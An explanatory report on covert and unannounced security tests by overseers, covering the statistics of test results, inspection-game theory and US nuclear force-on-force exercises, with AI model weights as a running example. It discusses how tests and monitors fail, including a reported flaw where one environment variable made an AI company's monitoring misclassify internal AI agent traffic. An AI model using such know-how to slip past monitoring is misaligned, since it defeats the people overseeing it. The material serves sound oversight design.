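# Unannounced and covert tests of security controls by overseers

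## What a covert, unannounced test is and what it is meant to show

A covert security test is an authorised attempt to get past a security measure when the people operating it do not know it is a test. For example, a government auditor might try to carry a fake bomb through an airport checkpoint to see whether the screeners find it, or a company might hire hackers to break into its network without telling its security staff. Regulators, inspectors general and company managers run such tests because the usual way of checking security, reading the rules and records, can miss what happens when someone tries to break the rules.

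A control is a rule, device or procedure meant to prevent or detect a forbidden act, such as a lock, a metal detector or a requirement that two people sign. An overseer is a body outside the tested unit's chain of command with the right to check that unit, such as a regulator, an external auditor or an inspector general (the watchdog inside a government department). The defenders are the staff and systems whose response the test measures.

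### One control, checked three ways

Suppose an AI company keeps the weights of its best model in a single file. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. The company's control is a two-person rule, which requires a second authorised employee to approve any request to copy the file. An overseer wants to know whether the rule works.

The easiest check is to read the policy. A careful overseer can learn, for instance, whether an engineer could approve her own request from another account, whether the rule covers backup copies, and who may waive it in an emergency. If the policy lets an administrator copy the file alone, the overseer has already found a weakness. But reading the policy can't show whether the staff follow it.

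The overseer might then inspect the settings and past logs to find out whether the storage software refuses a copy when no approval is on record, which accounts can override it, and whether every copy from the past six months has a second person's approval. This is much better evidence because it concerns things that happened. But the logs list only the copies that the logging system caught, so the overseer would miss a copy that went out through a forgotten backup server. The logs also don't show whether the approver read the request before approving it.

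The remaining check is to try to get the copy without the second person. A tester with an ordinary engineer's account requests the file directly from the storage system, then looks for a backup, then messages a colleague late on a Friday asking him to approve the request because the demo is on Monday. The overseer learns whether the software blocks the attempts, whether the colleague refuses, and whether an alarm reaches anyone who acts on it.

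These checks involve two separate questions. The first is about design, or whether a control would stop the forbidden act if it ran as written. The second is about operation, or whether the control does run as written, day to day, when someone tries to get past it. A control can fail on either count alone. If the policy exempts administrators, every employee can obey it and an administrator can still take the weights. If the policy has no exemptions but approvers accept every request, the design is sound but the control is useless. Reading the policy gives the overseer evidence about design, and the logs add indirect evidence about operation, while attempting a copy tests both at once.

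*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction between examination, which mostly means reviewing documents, settings and logs, and testing, which means hands-on work with the systems. The guide points out that documents record how an organisation intends its systems to be set up and run. Testing can give a more accurate picture of how secure the organisation is.

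Testing also has limits. Testers rarely have much time, so they cover less ground, and Scarfone and colleagues consider them less likely than examiners to find weaknesses in policy and configuration. In the example, a tester who tried three routes to the file could easily miss a fourth that an examiner would have found by spending ten minutes with the list of privileged accounts. A successful theft also does not show on its own whether the design or the operation was at fault. That takes further work, and Scarfone and colleagues recommend a root cause analysis after every assessment.

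### The auditors' version

Accountants make the same distinction in SOC 2 reports, which give an independent accountant's opinion on the controls of a company that provides services to other firms, often by holding their data. KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, an explainer from an audit firm, limits Type I to whether the company has designed its controls suitably and put them in place. Type II covers a longer period and adds whether the controls operated effectively. The Journal of Accountancy was already explaining in 2011 that the auditor's opinion covers the design of the controls and, only for some engagements, their operating effectiveness, together with the auditor's tests and the results.

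"Tests of operating effectiveness" usually involve sampling rather than attempts to break in. *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*, from the accounting firm Wolf & Company, describes random samples across a defined period. KirkpatrickPrice's auditors do fieldwork on a sample of days to observe the controls in use. In an example from an article by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the auditor takes a sample of the employees who left during the period and confirms that the company revoked their access and documented it in its ticketing system.

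A Type II auditor checking the two-person rule would pull a sample of past copies and look for the approval beside each one. This is more disciplined than the log inspection above but has the same weakness. The auditor samples only from events that the company's systems recorded, so the sample would miss any copy that bypassed those systems. A clean Type II report is decent evidence that employees who were not trying to evade the rule followed it, but much weaker evidence about anyone who was trying to evade it.

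### Four properties that people run together

European aviation law officially defines a test in the stronger sense. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/247* (2026), which replaced the quality-control annex to the EU's basic aviation security law, Regulation 300/2008, a test is a trial of security measures in which the national authority "simulates intent to commit an act of unlawful interference", the legal term for hijacking, sabotage and similar acts. The test examines how effectively the airport implements its existing measures, so in the terms used here it is a test of operation. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 18/2010* (2010) had already added this wording to the annex.

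The definition covers who runs the test and what the tester pretends to be, but not whether anybody has warned the screeners. The European Commission's 2026 text addresses this by adding a separate term, "overt test", for an *announced* exercise that simulates a security check or an attack. It therefore treats "overt" and "announced" as the same thing, which they are not. *Planning for Information Security Testing*, from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, also conflates them by putting the choice between covert and non-covert tests under the heading "Announcement".

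A test is unannounced when nobody has told the people being tested when it will come, so they cannot prepare by putting the best guards on shift or tidying the logs the night before. A test is covert when they do not know, while it is happening, that it is a test, so they do not behave differently because they are being tested.

A test can be unannounced without being covert, or covert without being unannounced. EU inspections must be unannounced unless the national authority considers that impracticable. But the 2010 rules had inspectors carry proof of identity, and the draft of the current annex, the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2025), kept that provision, so everyone can see that the visit is an inspection. Such a visit is good for finding problems that exist on arrival, such as a door propped open, but it is a poor test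 of how staff respond to an intruder, because they are on their best behaviour once they see the badge.

Scarfone and colleagues note that covert testing can take place with or without warning. For example, a company could tell its engineers that a tester will try to steal the weights at some point this quarter, and the engineer who receives the Friday message still would not know whether it came from the tester. The warning weakens the result, though, because everybody is a little more suspicious than usual for those three months.

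A test can be covert even if some people in the tested organisation know about it. NIST's one-sentence glossary entry *Covert Testing* describes a test carried out without the IT staff's knowledge but with the full knowledge and permission of upper management. The control team is the handful of people inside the organisation who know about the test and can stop it. Scarfone and colleagues describe a related arrangement in which a trusted third party makes sure that the defenders check that an attack is real before they respond. These arrangements are sensible, but a covert test of this kind measures the staff and not the managers who approved it. If the overseer worries that management itself cuts corners, managers who know the date can undermine the test by warning the staff.

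A test can also stop being covert without anyone giving it away, because the people under test may recognise the testers. At a February 2026 meeting of the European Civil Aviation Conference's group on security testing, members discussed how to keep tests covert where there are few testers and the people under test know them (ECAC, 2026). In *How Not to Red Team*, Micah Zenko describes the same problem at American airports, where screeners could recognise local testers. He adds that outright tip-offs happen "far too frequently" in both private and government testing.

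A test can be covert without being independent, and whoever designs it can choose an easy target, method and hour. In the NIST guide, an organisation's own management permits the covert test and usually commissions it. In the EU definition, the national authority carries out the simulation, and the 2010 rules required its auditors to have no contractual or financial obligation to the airport they check. Zenko's standard for a good probe includes both independence and surprise, along with methods that resemble those of a motivated adversary.

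A red team is a group of people authorized to imitate an attacker. A performance test is any test in which the defenders have to do something, as opposed to a review of documents or equipment. Not every performance test needs a red team, and some may be announced weeks ahead.

Existing practices combine the four properties differently. In the table, a force-on-force exercise is a mock armed attack on a nuclear site using simulated weapons.

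| Practice | Unannounced | Covert | Overseer designs it | Simulated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear force-on-force exercise (US) | No | No | Mostly; the operator can challenge the scenarios | Yes |
| Undercover test at an airport checkpoint | Yes | Yes, unless screeners recognise the tester | Yes, where a regulator or inspector general runs it | Yes |
| Surprise visit by inspectors with badges | Yes | No | Yes | No |
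| Red-team attack on a network | Usually | Usually | Only if a supervisor requires the test; otherwise management does | Yes |
| SOC 2 Type II audit | No | No | Partly; the company hires the auditor, who picks the samples | No |

### Why the nuclear exercises are not surprise tests

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock commando raids at commercial reactors, but these are not pure surprise tests because plant operators get advance notice. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, the notice is for safety and logistics, and lets operators organise two sets of guards, one to take part and one to go on protecting the plant. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* already gave the same reasons in July 2003.

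Besides the date, the operator learns the attack scenarios, which it receives after the inspectors' first week on site, according to a 2026 NRC staff paper. It then has two weeks to object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat, the official description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. The agency has so far written the scenarios with little help from operators. But the commissioners voted on 3 April 2026 to use operators' resources in developing the scenarios, while keeping the power to review and approve them, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026).

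The same staff paper reports that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors could not readily see in security plans. If guards lose even when they know an attack is coming, the overseer has found a serious problem, since guards without warning are unlikely to do better. If the guards win, the exercise shows that prepared guards with a sound plan can beat a particular attack, but not whether the night shift would notice an attack in an ordinary week.

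### What covertness buys, and its price

Covert testing is meant to fill that gap. Scarfone and colleagues argue that a covert test gives a better indication of everyday security because the system administrators are not on heightened alert. This matters a great deal for the two-person rule because software can enforce only part of it. The rest depends on whether a busy colleague asks what the copy is for, which they will do if they know an auditor is watching.

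Covert testing takes considerable time and money because testers must work slowly to stay hidden. Scarfone and colleagues also rate it as riskier than overt testing, which organisations use more often. A covert test is a poor way to list weaknesses, because the testers normally get in through the most rudimentary flaw they can find and leave everything they did not need to touch unexamined. They stop at an agreed boundary, such as a certain level of access, to show that damage was possible without causing it. Real attackers have no such boundary and can take as long as they like.

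Sometimes a covert test isn't possible. The 2025 draft of the EU annex let authorities replace or supplement covert tests with overt ones when they could not gather a representative sample, for instance because an airport seldom uses the measure in question, or when local conditions would spoil the test. A small airport where everyone knows the inspector by sight would seem to meet the second condition.

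## What passes and failures prove: statistics and game theory

Suppose a tester makes a single attempt to copy an AI company's model weights without a second person's approval. If she gets the file, the overseer knows that a path to the weights exists, however many earlier tests the company passed. This refutes the claim that the company's controls work, because that claim covers every route and every shift. If a colleague refuses her request and reports it, the overseer knows only that the defenders stopped one person using one method on one day, which barely supports the claim.

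Whether a miss is more informative than a pass depends on the claim the overseer is testing. A single miss is as weak as a single pass as evidence of the detection rate, which is the share of attempts that the defenders notice and stop. Defenders who catch only 5% of attempts can pass one test, and defenders who catch 95% can fail one. An overseer who wants to know how often airport screeners find guns therefore learns little from either result. But a thief needs to copy an AI model's weights only once, so an overseer protecting them learns a great deal from a single miss.

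### What a run of passes supports

Call the true detection rate d. If every test has the same chance of ending in detection, and no result affects the next, then the defenders catch n attempts in a row with probability d^n. A low d makes a long run of catches unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, and setting d^n = 0.05 gives the lowest rate that the run leaves plausible:

lower 95% bound = 0.05^(1/n)

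One pass therefore supports only the claim that the detection rate is at least 5%. Two passes in a row support at least 22%, 29 support 90%, 59 support 95%, and 299 support 99%.

The 95% means that bounds calculated this way fall at or below the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that these particular defenders have a 95% chance of being that good, because that chance also depends on how good they were likely to be before the test.

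Requiring a perfect run would fail many good defenders. Staff who catch 95% of attempts would get through 29 tests without a miss only 23% of the time. An overseer could allow one miss, but she would then need 46 tests to support the same 90% detection rate.

When the defenders catch some attempts and miss others, the overseer can calculate both a lower and an upper bound on the true detection rate. News reports gave a tally of 3 detections in 70 undercover tests at American airport checkpoints in 2015, a detection rate of 4.3%. By the exact method, the lower bound is 0.9%, the lowest true rate at which 3 or more detections would occur at least 2.5% of the time. The upper bound is 12.0%, the highest true rate at which 3 or fewer would occur at least 2.5% of the time. At that rate, the defenders would catch 8 or 9 of 70 attempts on average.

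Seventy tests are too few to distinguish a detection rate of 2% from one of 10%, but they are enough to reject any claim that the defenders stop most attempts. Even at the upper end of the confidence interval for the detection rate, the testers get through 88% of the time.

### What leaks do to the record

These calculations assume that the defenders did not know a test was coming. Suppose instead that somebody tips them off about a share L of the tests, and that they always pass a test they know about. The record then shows

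observed rate = L + (1 − L)d

If staff actually catch half of all attempts (d = 0.5) and 40% of the tests leak (L = 0.4), then out of every 100 tests they pass the 40 leaked ones and catch 30 of the other 60, for a recorded pass rate of 70%.

Running more tests shrinks the random error but not the bias from leaks, so after 10,000 tests the overseer would have a very narrow interval around the wrong number. Leaks also make a run of passes weaker evidence. The last column of the table assumes that each test independently has a 40% chance of leaking.

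| Tests passed in a row | Detection rate supported, no leaks | Detection rate supported, 40% leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | none |
| 2 | 22% | none |
| 5 | 55% | 25% |
| 10 | 74% | 57% |
| 29 | 90% | 84% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

With leaks on this scale, up to three passes in a row do not show that staff can catch a real intruder. Staff who never catch one would still pass three tests in a row 6.4% of the time through tip-offs alone.

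An overseer can try to estimate L by running the same tests with two teams, one of which is much less likely to leak. If the outside team's tests never leak and it records a rate of 50%, while the local team records 70%, the formula gives L = (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

At the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, local staff tested their own airports, and teams sent by headquarters ran the same scenarios as a check. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, compared the results of about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. At checkpoints, the headquarters teams found lower detection rates than the local teams in all three six-month periods, and the gap exceeded the TSA's own tolerance. For checked baggage, the two sets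 of results agreed well enough.

GAO saw practices in the local tests that could reveal that a test was under way, so leaks are a likely cause of the gap, though perhaps not the only one. About 80 local teams built their own test bags from partly non-standard items, and some of those bags may have been easier to spot. The rates are classified, so nobody outside the government can calculate L.

### Averages and the weakest path

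A detection rate is an average over the attempts the testers chose to make, and an attacker may choose differently. Suppose there are five routes to the weights file, and the defenders stop 95% of attempts on four of them but only 10% on the fifth. If the testers try each route equally often, the average is 78%. A thief who picks a route at random succeeds 22% of the time, while a thief who knows about the fifth route succeeds 90% of the time. If the testers try only the four familiar routes, they will record a detection rate of about 95%.

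Real attackers fall between these two thieves, since few know every weakness in advance. But insiders and people who patiently probe the controls know more than most.

The TSA's choice of scenarios had this problem. Its 2016 risk assessment included 20 attack scenarios that used the expedited lanes for pre-approved travellers, who keep their shoes on and their laptops in their bags. GAO found only one scenario using these lanes among the 30 that the TSA's Security Operations office planned for 2017. Officials told GAO they relied mainly on professional judgement and wanted to cover the breadth of the screening procedures. This is a reasonable way to find out whether screeners follow their instructions, but a poor way to estimate how a terrorist would fare, because the terrorist may prefer the lane with fewer checks.

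The weakest route can also be one that no outsider would think to try. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on placing evaluators inside AI companies, describes a flaw that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found during a pilot assessment at Anthropic. Changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start) caused the company's monitoring to misclassify traffic from internal AI agents, which made that traffic much less likely to be examined. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A tester working through a standard list of attacks could have recorded a long run of detections without ever testing for it.

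An overseer who tests 10 of 400 sites can generalize to the other 390 only if she chose the 10 at random. Before 2016 the TSA's other testing office, Inspection, could not extend its findings beyond the airports it had visited. It then hired statisticians, who now set the number of airports and draw them at random, and it requires a confidence interval beside every detection rate. In one scenario its testers made 280 attempts. If those attempts were independent and the detection rate were near one half, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way.

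Keeping the tests independent also takes effort. Screeners who have just faced a test warn the others, so Inspection's testers hit several checkpoints at the same time and then leave the airport. The office also throws out results from officers who have already faced the same item. If it kept those results, its 280 tests would provide less information than 280 independent tests.

Inspection chooses airports at random but bases its scenarios on current intelligence about how terrorists might attack. This combination is right because random selection lets the overseer generalise across sites, while deliberately searching for the worst case guards against an attacker who does the same. Nobody could choose attack routes at random anyway, since nobody has a complete list of them, and a route such as a forgotten backup server is dangerous because it isn't on the list.

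Random samples of records also rarely catch rare events. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, consider a store of spent nuclear fuel where someone has broken the seal on one of 100 casks. An inspector who checks 50 seals has a 50% chance of finding the broken one. By the same formula, an auditor who draws 25 approvals from a year's 1,000 has a 2.5% chance of finding the only fraudulent one, or about a 22% chance of finding at least one if there are ten. A covert test doesn't depend on a violation having already happened, because the tester attempts one.

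### Why the overseer should be unpredictable

In practice, defenders and attackers watch the overseer and adjust, rather than keeping the fixed habits assumed so far. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), a study for the RAND Corporation, treated this as a game. The inspector may examine only a fixed number of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests, and faces an opponent who can tamper with what there is to sample. Work of this kind grew into the theory of inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks somebody who has a motive to break the rules.

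No fixed plan is stable in such a game. If the inspector is certain to come in March, the violator behaves in March and cheats in April. If the violator is certain to behave, the inspector would rather skip the visit, and then the violator gains by cheating. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act partly at random, with odds that the other side cannot exploit.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives those odds for a version in which the violator can count the inspector's visits. Suppose there are 12 months and one inspection. The violator plans to cheat once, an inspection in the same month always catches him, and being caught costs him as much as success would gain him. The inspector should then come in January with probability 1/13. If she hasn't come by February the probability rises to 1/12, then 1/11, and so on. Viewed from the start of the year, each month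 up to November has a 1 in 13 chance and December has 2 in 13.

One inspection a year is too little to stop this violator. If he cheats in January, he wins the prize 12 times out of 13 and loses the same amount once, for an average profit of 11/13 of the prize. After the inspection, he can cheat without risk until the end of the year.

The inspector does better if she can publicly commit to her odds of inspecting, for example by letting a verifiable random device decide each month. *Recursive Inspection Games* extends an earlier result of this kind by Maschler. When the violator knows the odds and believes them, he cheats only after the inspections run out. *Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), also highlights the inspector's role as a leader who announces her strategy. An overseer should therefore keep the dates secret and publish the odds. She should also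 let chance decide afresh each month instead of setting a fixed annual quota, so that a test in March doesn't make it safe to cheat in April.

A field experiment in Chile supports some of this. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, worked with the national fisheries agency in 70 municipalities during the September ban on selling hake, an endangered fish. Inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others at unpredictable times, and the researchers sent mystery shoppers to check whether vendors still sold the fish. Many vendors hid it, or put it on ice and claimed it was caught legally in August. Predictable visits did not work. Visiting more often backfired because vendors learned the routine sooner and hid the fish better, while less frequent visits at unpredictable times cut sales substantially.

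The Chilean inspectors came openly to fine people, unlike overseers who covertly test security staff. Still, the experiment gives overseers a reason to vary the method as well as the date, because people who face the same test repeatedly learn how to pass it.

An overseer can also choose at random where to spend a limited budget. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses an inspector who must divide her resources between two parties and may miss a violation even when she looks. If each extra hour spent inspecting a party adds more to the chance of detection than the hour before, she should pick one party at random and spend everything on it. If each hour adds less, she should split the effort. Covert tests probably have increasing returns, at least on a small budget. A tester with an incomplete cover story and too little time to prepare will give herself away, so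 a few well-prepared tests at randomly chosen sites should teach the overseer more than poorly prepared tests at every site.

### When testing deters

A violator who succeeds gains g, and one who is caught loses K. If he thinks the chance of being caught is p, then cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pK to him on average, compared with nothing for obeying. Cheating stops paying when

p > g/(g + K)

This is a special case of the threshold in von Stengel's paper, which also allows the rewards for obeying to vary. Only the ratio of gain to loss matters. If the loss K is 19 times the gain g, a 5% chance of being caught is enough to deter a violation. If the two are equal, the chance must be 50%.

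Avenhaus and Krieger stress that in many applications, inspectors can estimate the gains and losses only very roughly or not at all. This is even harder when the people under inspection have different motives. Administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency wanted one standard of detection that would suit every country. The statistician Carl Bennett commented that they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem".

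Covert tests of staff deter laziness more easily than any other behaviour. Suppose an employee receives 200 requests a month to approve copies of files, and two of them come from testers. Approving a request without reading it saves him five minutes but carries a 1% chance of failing a test. He is better off reading each request if the penalty for failing is worse for him than losing 99 times the five minutes he saves, or about eight hours. A modest penalty is enough for that. For example, GAO notes that American airport screeners who fail a covert test must complete remedial training before they return to that task. A fairly small number of tests can therefore keep honest but busy people attentive, provided that somebody follows up on the failures.

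### The solicited accomplice

A bribed employee has far more to gain. Suppose a stranger offers an engineer money to copy the weights, and the engineer thinks the stranger is a tester with probability q. If he accepts, he loses K if it's a test and gains g if the offer is real. He refuses when q exceeds g/(g + K), the same threshold as before.

Suppose the bribe is $200,000, and losing his career and facing prosecution would be as bad for him as losing $2 million. The threshold is then 0.2/2.2, or about 9%. If he believes that testers make one approach for every ten that real thieves make, q is 1/11, which is exactly at the threshold.

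Real approaches of this kind are presumably rare, which helps the overseer a great deal. If employees expect one genuine offer every two years across the company and two tests a year, then four out of five offers are tests and q is 80%. At those odds, a thief would have to offer more than $8 million to make accepting worthwhile. In this model, testing raises the price of an accomplice but never makes one unobtainable, because the thief sets g.

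The closest existing work is probably Spengler's doctoral thesis, *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption* (2014), which models a corrupt client, an official and an inspector who checks at random. A solicitation test differs because the inspector poses as the client.

The calculation treats the test as the engineer's only risk. If he thinks 5% of real thefts also end in arrest, a 4.3% chance of a test is enough to make him refuse the $200,000. Including the risk of arrest helps the overseer, but most other corrections to the calculation don't.

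The model's most doubtful assumption is that a test looks like the real thing. A foreign intelligence service can spend a year befriending the engineer and pay him $50,000 in advance. An overseer is unlikely to do either, so an engineer who asks for money up front can screen out most testers. His q for the remaining offers may be close to zero, however many tests the company runs. The model also reduces every motive to money, so it doesn't apply well to an employee who wants to publish the weights on principle, or one whose family has been threatened.

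The engineer's belief about q is what matters, and the overseer can influence it only if employees know that such tests happen. Leaks also do damage here, because an offer that arrives without a warning is then more likely to be real. If friends in the security team warn employees about 40% of the tests, q for an offer without a warning falls from 80% to 71%. If every test leaks, an engineer who has heard nothing can be sure that the offer is real.

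Deterrence can also hinder honest staff. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter from a book on the mathematics of verification, points out that both sides in an inspection want to avoid false alarms. An engineer who suspects that every odd request is a trap may refuse a colleague who urgently needs a file to fix an outage. The threshold predicts only that he will turn the stranger down, not that he will report the request. If he tells nobody, the thief can try the next engineer, so an overseer who wants warning of a real attempt has to score reporting separately from refusal.

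## Mock attacks on nuclear plants run by the regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, at commercial nuclear power plants since 1991. The attackers try to reach the equipment that keeps the reactor safe and pretend to destroy it. The plant has advance notice, but the exercises still test whether its defence holds up against people trying to beat it. The NRC publishes how often defences fail. In April 2026 the commissioners decided that plants will run the exercises themselves after 2028, with the NRC observing.

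### The attack a plant must be able to defeat

Each exercise draws on the design basis threat, which sets the number of attackers, their training, their weapons and the size of any vehicle bomb. The details are not public, but GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit of the programme for Congress, gives the general description from the NRC's published rules, which is of several well-trained and dedicated people with hand-carried weapons, helped by an insider who knows the plant.

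In the late 1970s, the NRC wrote the first version of the design basis threat, its description of the attack that plants must be able to defend against. It added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion the same year at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. In April 2003, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, it raised the number of attackers, lengthened the list of weapons and enlarged the bomb.

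The threat that plants must prepare for does not include an assault from the air. Since 1967 the rules have also excused plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", a phrase the agency adopted with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind.

The 2003 revision also drew criticism for the way the NRC decided what to leave out. The agency's threat analysts drafted a list of weapons from intelligence about terrorist attacks, then dropped some after the nuclear industry objected that they were too expensive to defend against or were the government's responsibility. NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, rather than from the objections. GAO's auditors thought the process at least made it look as if the industry had influenced the list. The commissioners then removed two more weapons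 that the analysts considered plausible, without agreeing on criteria for what a private guard force should have to defend against.

A plant that wins an exercise has beaten the kind of attackers the NRC thinks a private company can reasonably be asked to fight. How well it would do in a real attack depends on how closely the real attackers resemble the mock ones.

### Two weeks on site

According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, an inspection in 2025 took two separate weeks at the plant. In the first, called planning week, inspectors tour the site, study the plant's defence plan and note how many guards it uses and where they stand. They also run tabletop drills, playing out attacks on a mock-up of the site and discussing what police and emergency officials would do.

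The inspectors then write attack scenarios aimed at the weak points they think they have found, based on what they learned on site and in earlier inspections. Active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command, which is in charge of American commando units, advise them.

At the end of the week, the inspectors give the scenarios to the mock adversary force, the team that will play the attackers, which turns them into detailed mission plans. Once the inspectors have approved the plans, the plant receives them too, because its staff have to work out the simulations and the instructions for the controllers, who act as referees. The attackers rehearse during the two weeks in which the plant can object to the scenarios. From 2027 this period will be three weeks, a change the NRC made after outside feedback.

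The mock attacks take place in the second week. The attackers and the guards taking part use laser-equipped guns that fire blanks, and sensors register the hits. The attackers win if they destroy a complete "target set", the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the water that cools the spent fuel. An inspection in 2025 normally included two exercises.

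The NRC gave each exercise one of four results:

| Result | What happened |
|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved defence plan and protected the target set |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the target set before the guards stopped them |
| Ineffective | The defence failed and the attackers destroyed the whole target set |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise so badly that nobody could tell who would have won |

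The NRC may rate an exercise indeterminate when the guards stop every attacker but use tactics that the defence plan did not anticipate or that conflict with their training. This makes sense if the purpose is to test the plan, since a lucky improvisation is no evidence that the plan works.

Federal law requires the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest that could affect the results. To do this, the agency uses an attacking team that is independent of the plant, supplies the laser equipment, and writes the scenarios. According to the NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, manages one of the two attacking teams, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other. Inspectors and special-operations advisers supervise both teams, but the attackers still work for organisations that would rather see the plants win, which limits their independence. This makes it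 more important that the NRC writes the scenarios and supplies the equipment.

### What the plant knows, and what goes untested

The plant knows the date and scenario of the mock attack, the time window in which it will begin and, from the design basis threat, the largest number of attackers it can face. The guards who defend the plant in the exercise are not supposed to know the scenario, but the colleagues who prepare the exercise do, so there could be a leak like the one that spoiled a test at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee.

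The regulator has good reasons to give plants notice of mock attacks. The NRC pointed out in 2003 that a plant needs people to control and monitor the fight as well as two guard forces. An unannounced drill might be feasible for a single alarm or gate, but a covert mock raid could get somebody killed because the guards carry real weapons.

The drawback is that the exercise cannot detect carelessness. GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) describes a guard whom an NRC inspector found asleep on duty for more than half an hour. At another plant, an officer falsified logs to show he had checked doors and barriers in a vital area while he was somewhere else. He was the area's only protection at the time. Neither man would have behaved this way during an exercise, because inspectors would have been on site and he would have expected an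 attack that evening.

Knowing the maximum number of attackers can also distort how guards fight, since they would not know it in a real attack. At one site that GAO's auditors visited for the 2006 audit, guards left their outdoor positions once they had accounted for as many attackers as the design basis threat allows, even though some of those positions covered a breach that the attackers had made in the perimeter.

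Other parts of the defence go untested because of how the exercises are run. An exercise ends when the guards stop the attackers, so if that happens at the outer fence, the guards inside the reactor building are not tested. Industry officials told GAO that the exercises would be more valuable if the attackers could challenge every layer of the defence. Exercises also do not directly test whether the police would arrive in time, since the plant only simulates calling them.

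### The programme of the 1990s

The NRC called its first version of the programme the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation. No law required it, and the plants took part by agreement. Edwin Lyman reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that by 1998 the agency had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that at 27 of those tested (47%) the guards failed to stop the attackers from causing a simulated meltdown. Lyman is director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has argued for tighter security for more than two decades.

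GAO's auditors later read the reports on all 80 evaluations up to September 2001 and counted 29 (36%) in which the plant lost at least one exercise. Both counts can be right if plants lost only 2 of the last 23 evaluations, or if the two sources define a loss differently. By these counts, a third to a half of the plants lost to a mock attack they knew about in advance.

The NRC gave plants up to 12 months' notice, and many used it to add guards, fences and firing positions or to give their guards extra training. According to GAO, the reports recorded such improvements in 45 of the 80 evaluations. Ten of those 45 plants lost an exercise (22%), compared with 19 of the 35 that appeared to rely on their normal defences (54%).

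This comparison is probably the best evidence on how much advance notice inflates results, but it has a serious flaw. The reports mention extra guards in only 11 cases, whereas an NRC official told the auditors that 52 of the first 55 evaluations used more guards than the plant's security plan required, by an average of 80%. If he was right, many of the 35 "normal" plants also had extra guards, and their 54% loss rate understates how often plants would have lost with ordinary staffing.

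Plants could also go back to their old defences afterwards, because the NRC could hold them only to their approved security plans, which didn't include the extra guards and fences. The Department of Energy, which runs the same kind of exercise at its own nuclear sites, also gave up to a year's notice and let sites strengthen their defences. But any improvement made for an exercise became a permanent part of the site's security plan, and inspectors returned to check that it was still there. Overseers in other fields who have to give notice could copy this rule to make such improvements last.

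The mock attackers were weak as well. They were off-duty guards, guards from other plants and managers. They had no training in terrorist tactics, and some had an interest in the plant winning. Most carried rubber guns, so referees had to judge by eye who had shot whom. In one exercise, the referees could not tell when anyone had fired.

The NRC also never used some of the capabilities in its own design basis threat, so the tests were easier than the official standard. The official who had run the programme told GAO that attackers with the full capabilities would have won too often, and he feared that this would end the programme.

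Lyman writes that the industry, embarrassed by the results, pushed the NRC to shut the programme down, and the NRC did so in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the testing team, filed a formal dissent. After he and other staff went to the press, the agency reinstated the programme, but it also began to consider an industry proposal to let plants run their own exercises while the NRC only observed. In a second dissent, Orrik called the proposal "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". By Lyman's account, the NRC was on its way to adopting it when the attacks of September 2001 made weaker security politically impossible.

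### What changed after 2001, and what didn't

The NRC suspended the exercises after the September 11 attacks, ran pilots from 2003 and relaunched the programme in November 2004. In 2005 Congress required exercises at least once every three years. The new programme addressed most of the criticisms auditors had made in 2003.

| | 1991–2001 | From late 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency at each plant | About every 8 years | Every 3 years |
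| Advance notice | Up to 12 months | 8 to 12 weeks, as of 2006 |
| Attackers | Off-duty guards and managers | A standing team with training in military tactics |
| Weapons | Mostly rubber guns | Lasers and sensors |
| Threat used | Some capabilities never tested | Many features of the tougher 2003 threat |

In November 2000, the NRC stopped plants from adding guards, firing positions or barriers for an exercise, but it ran only eight more evaluations before the suspension.

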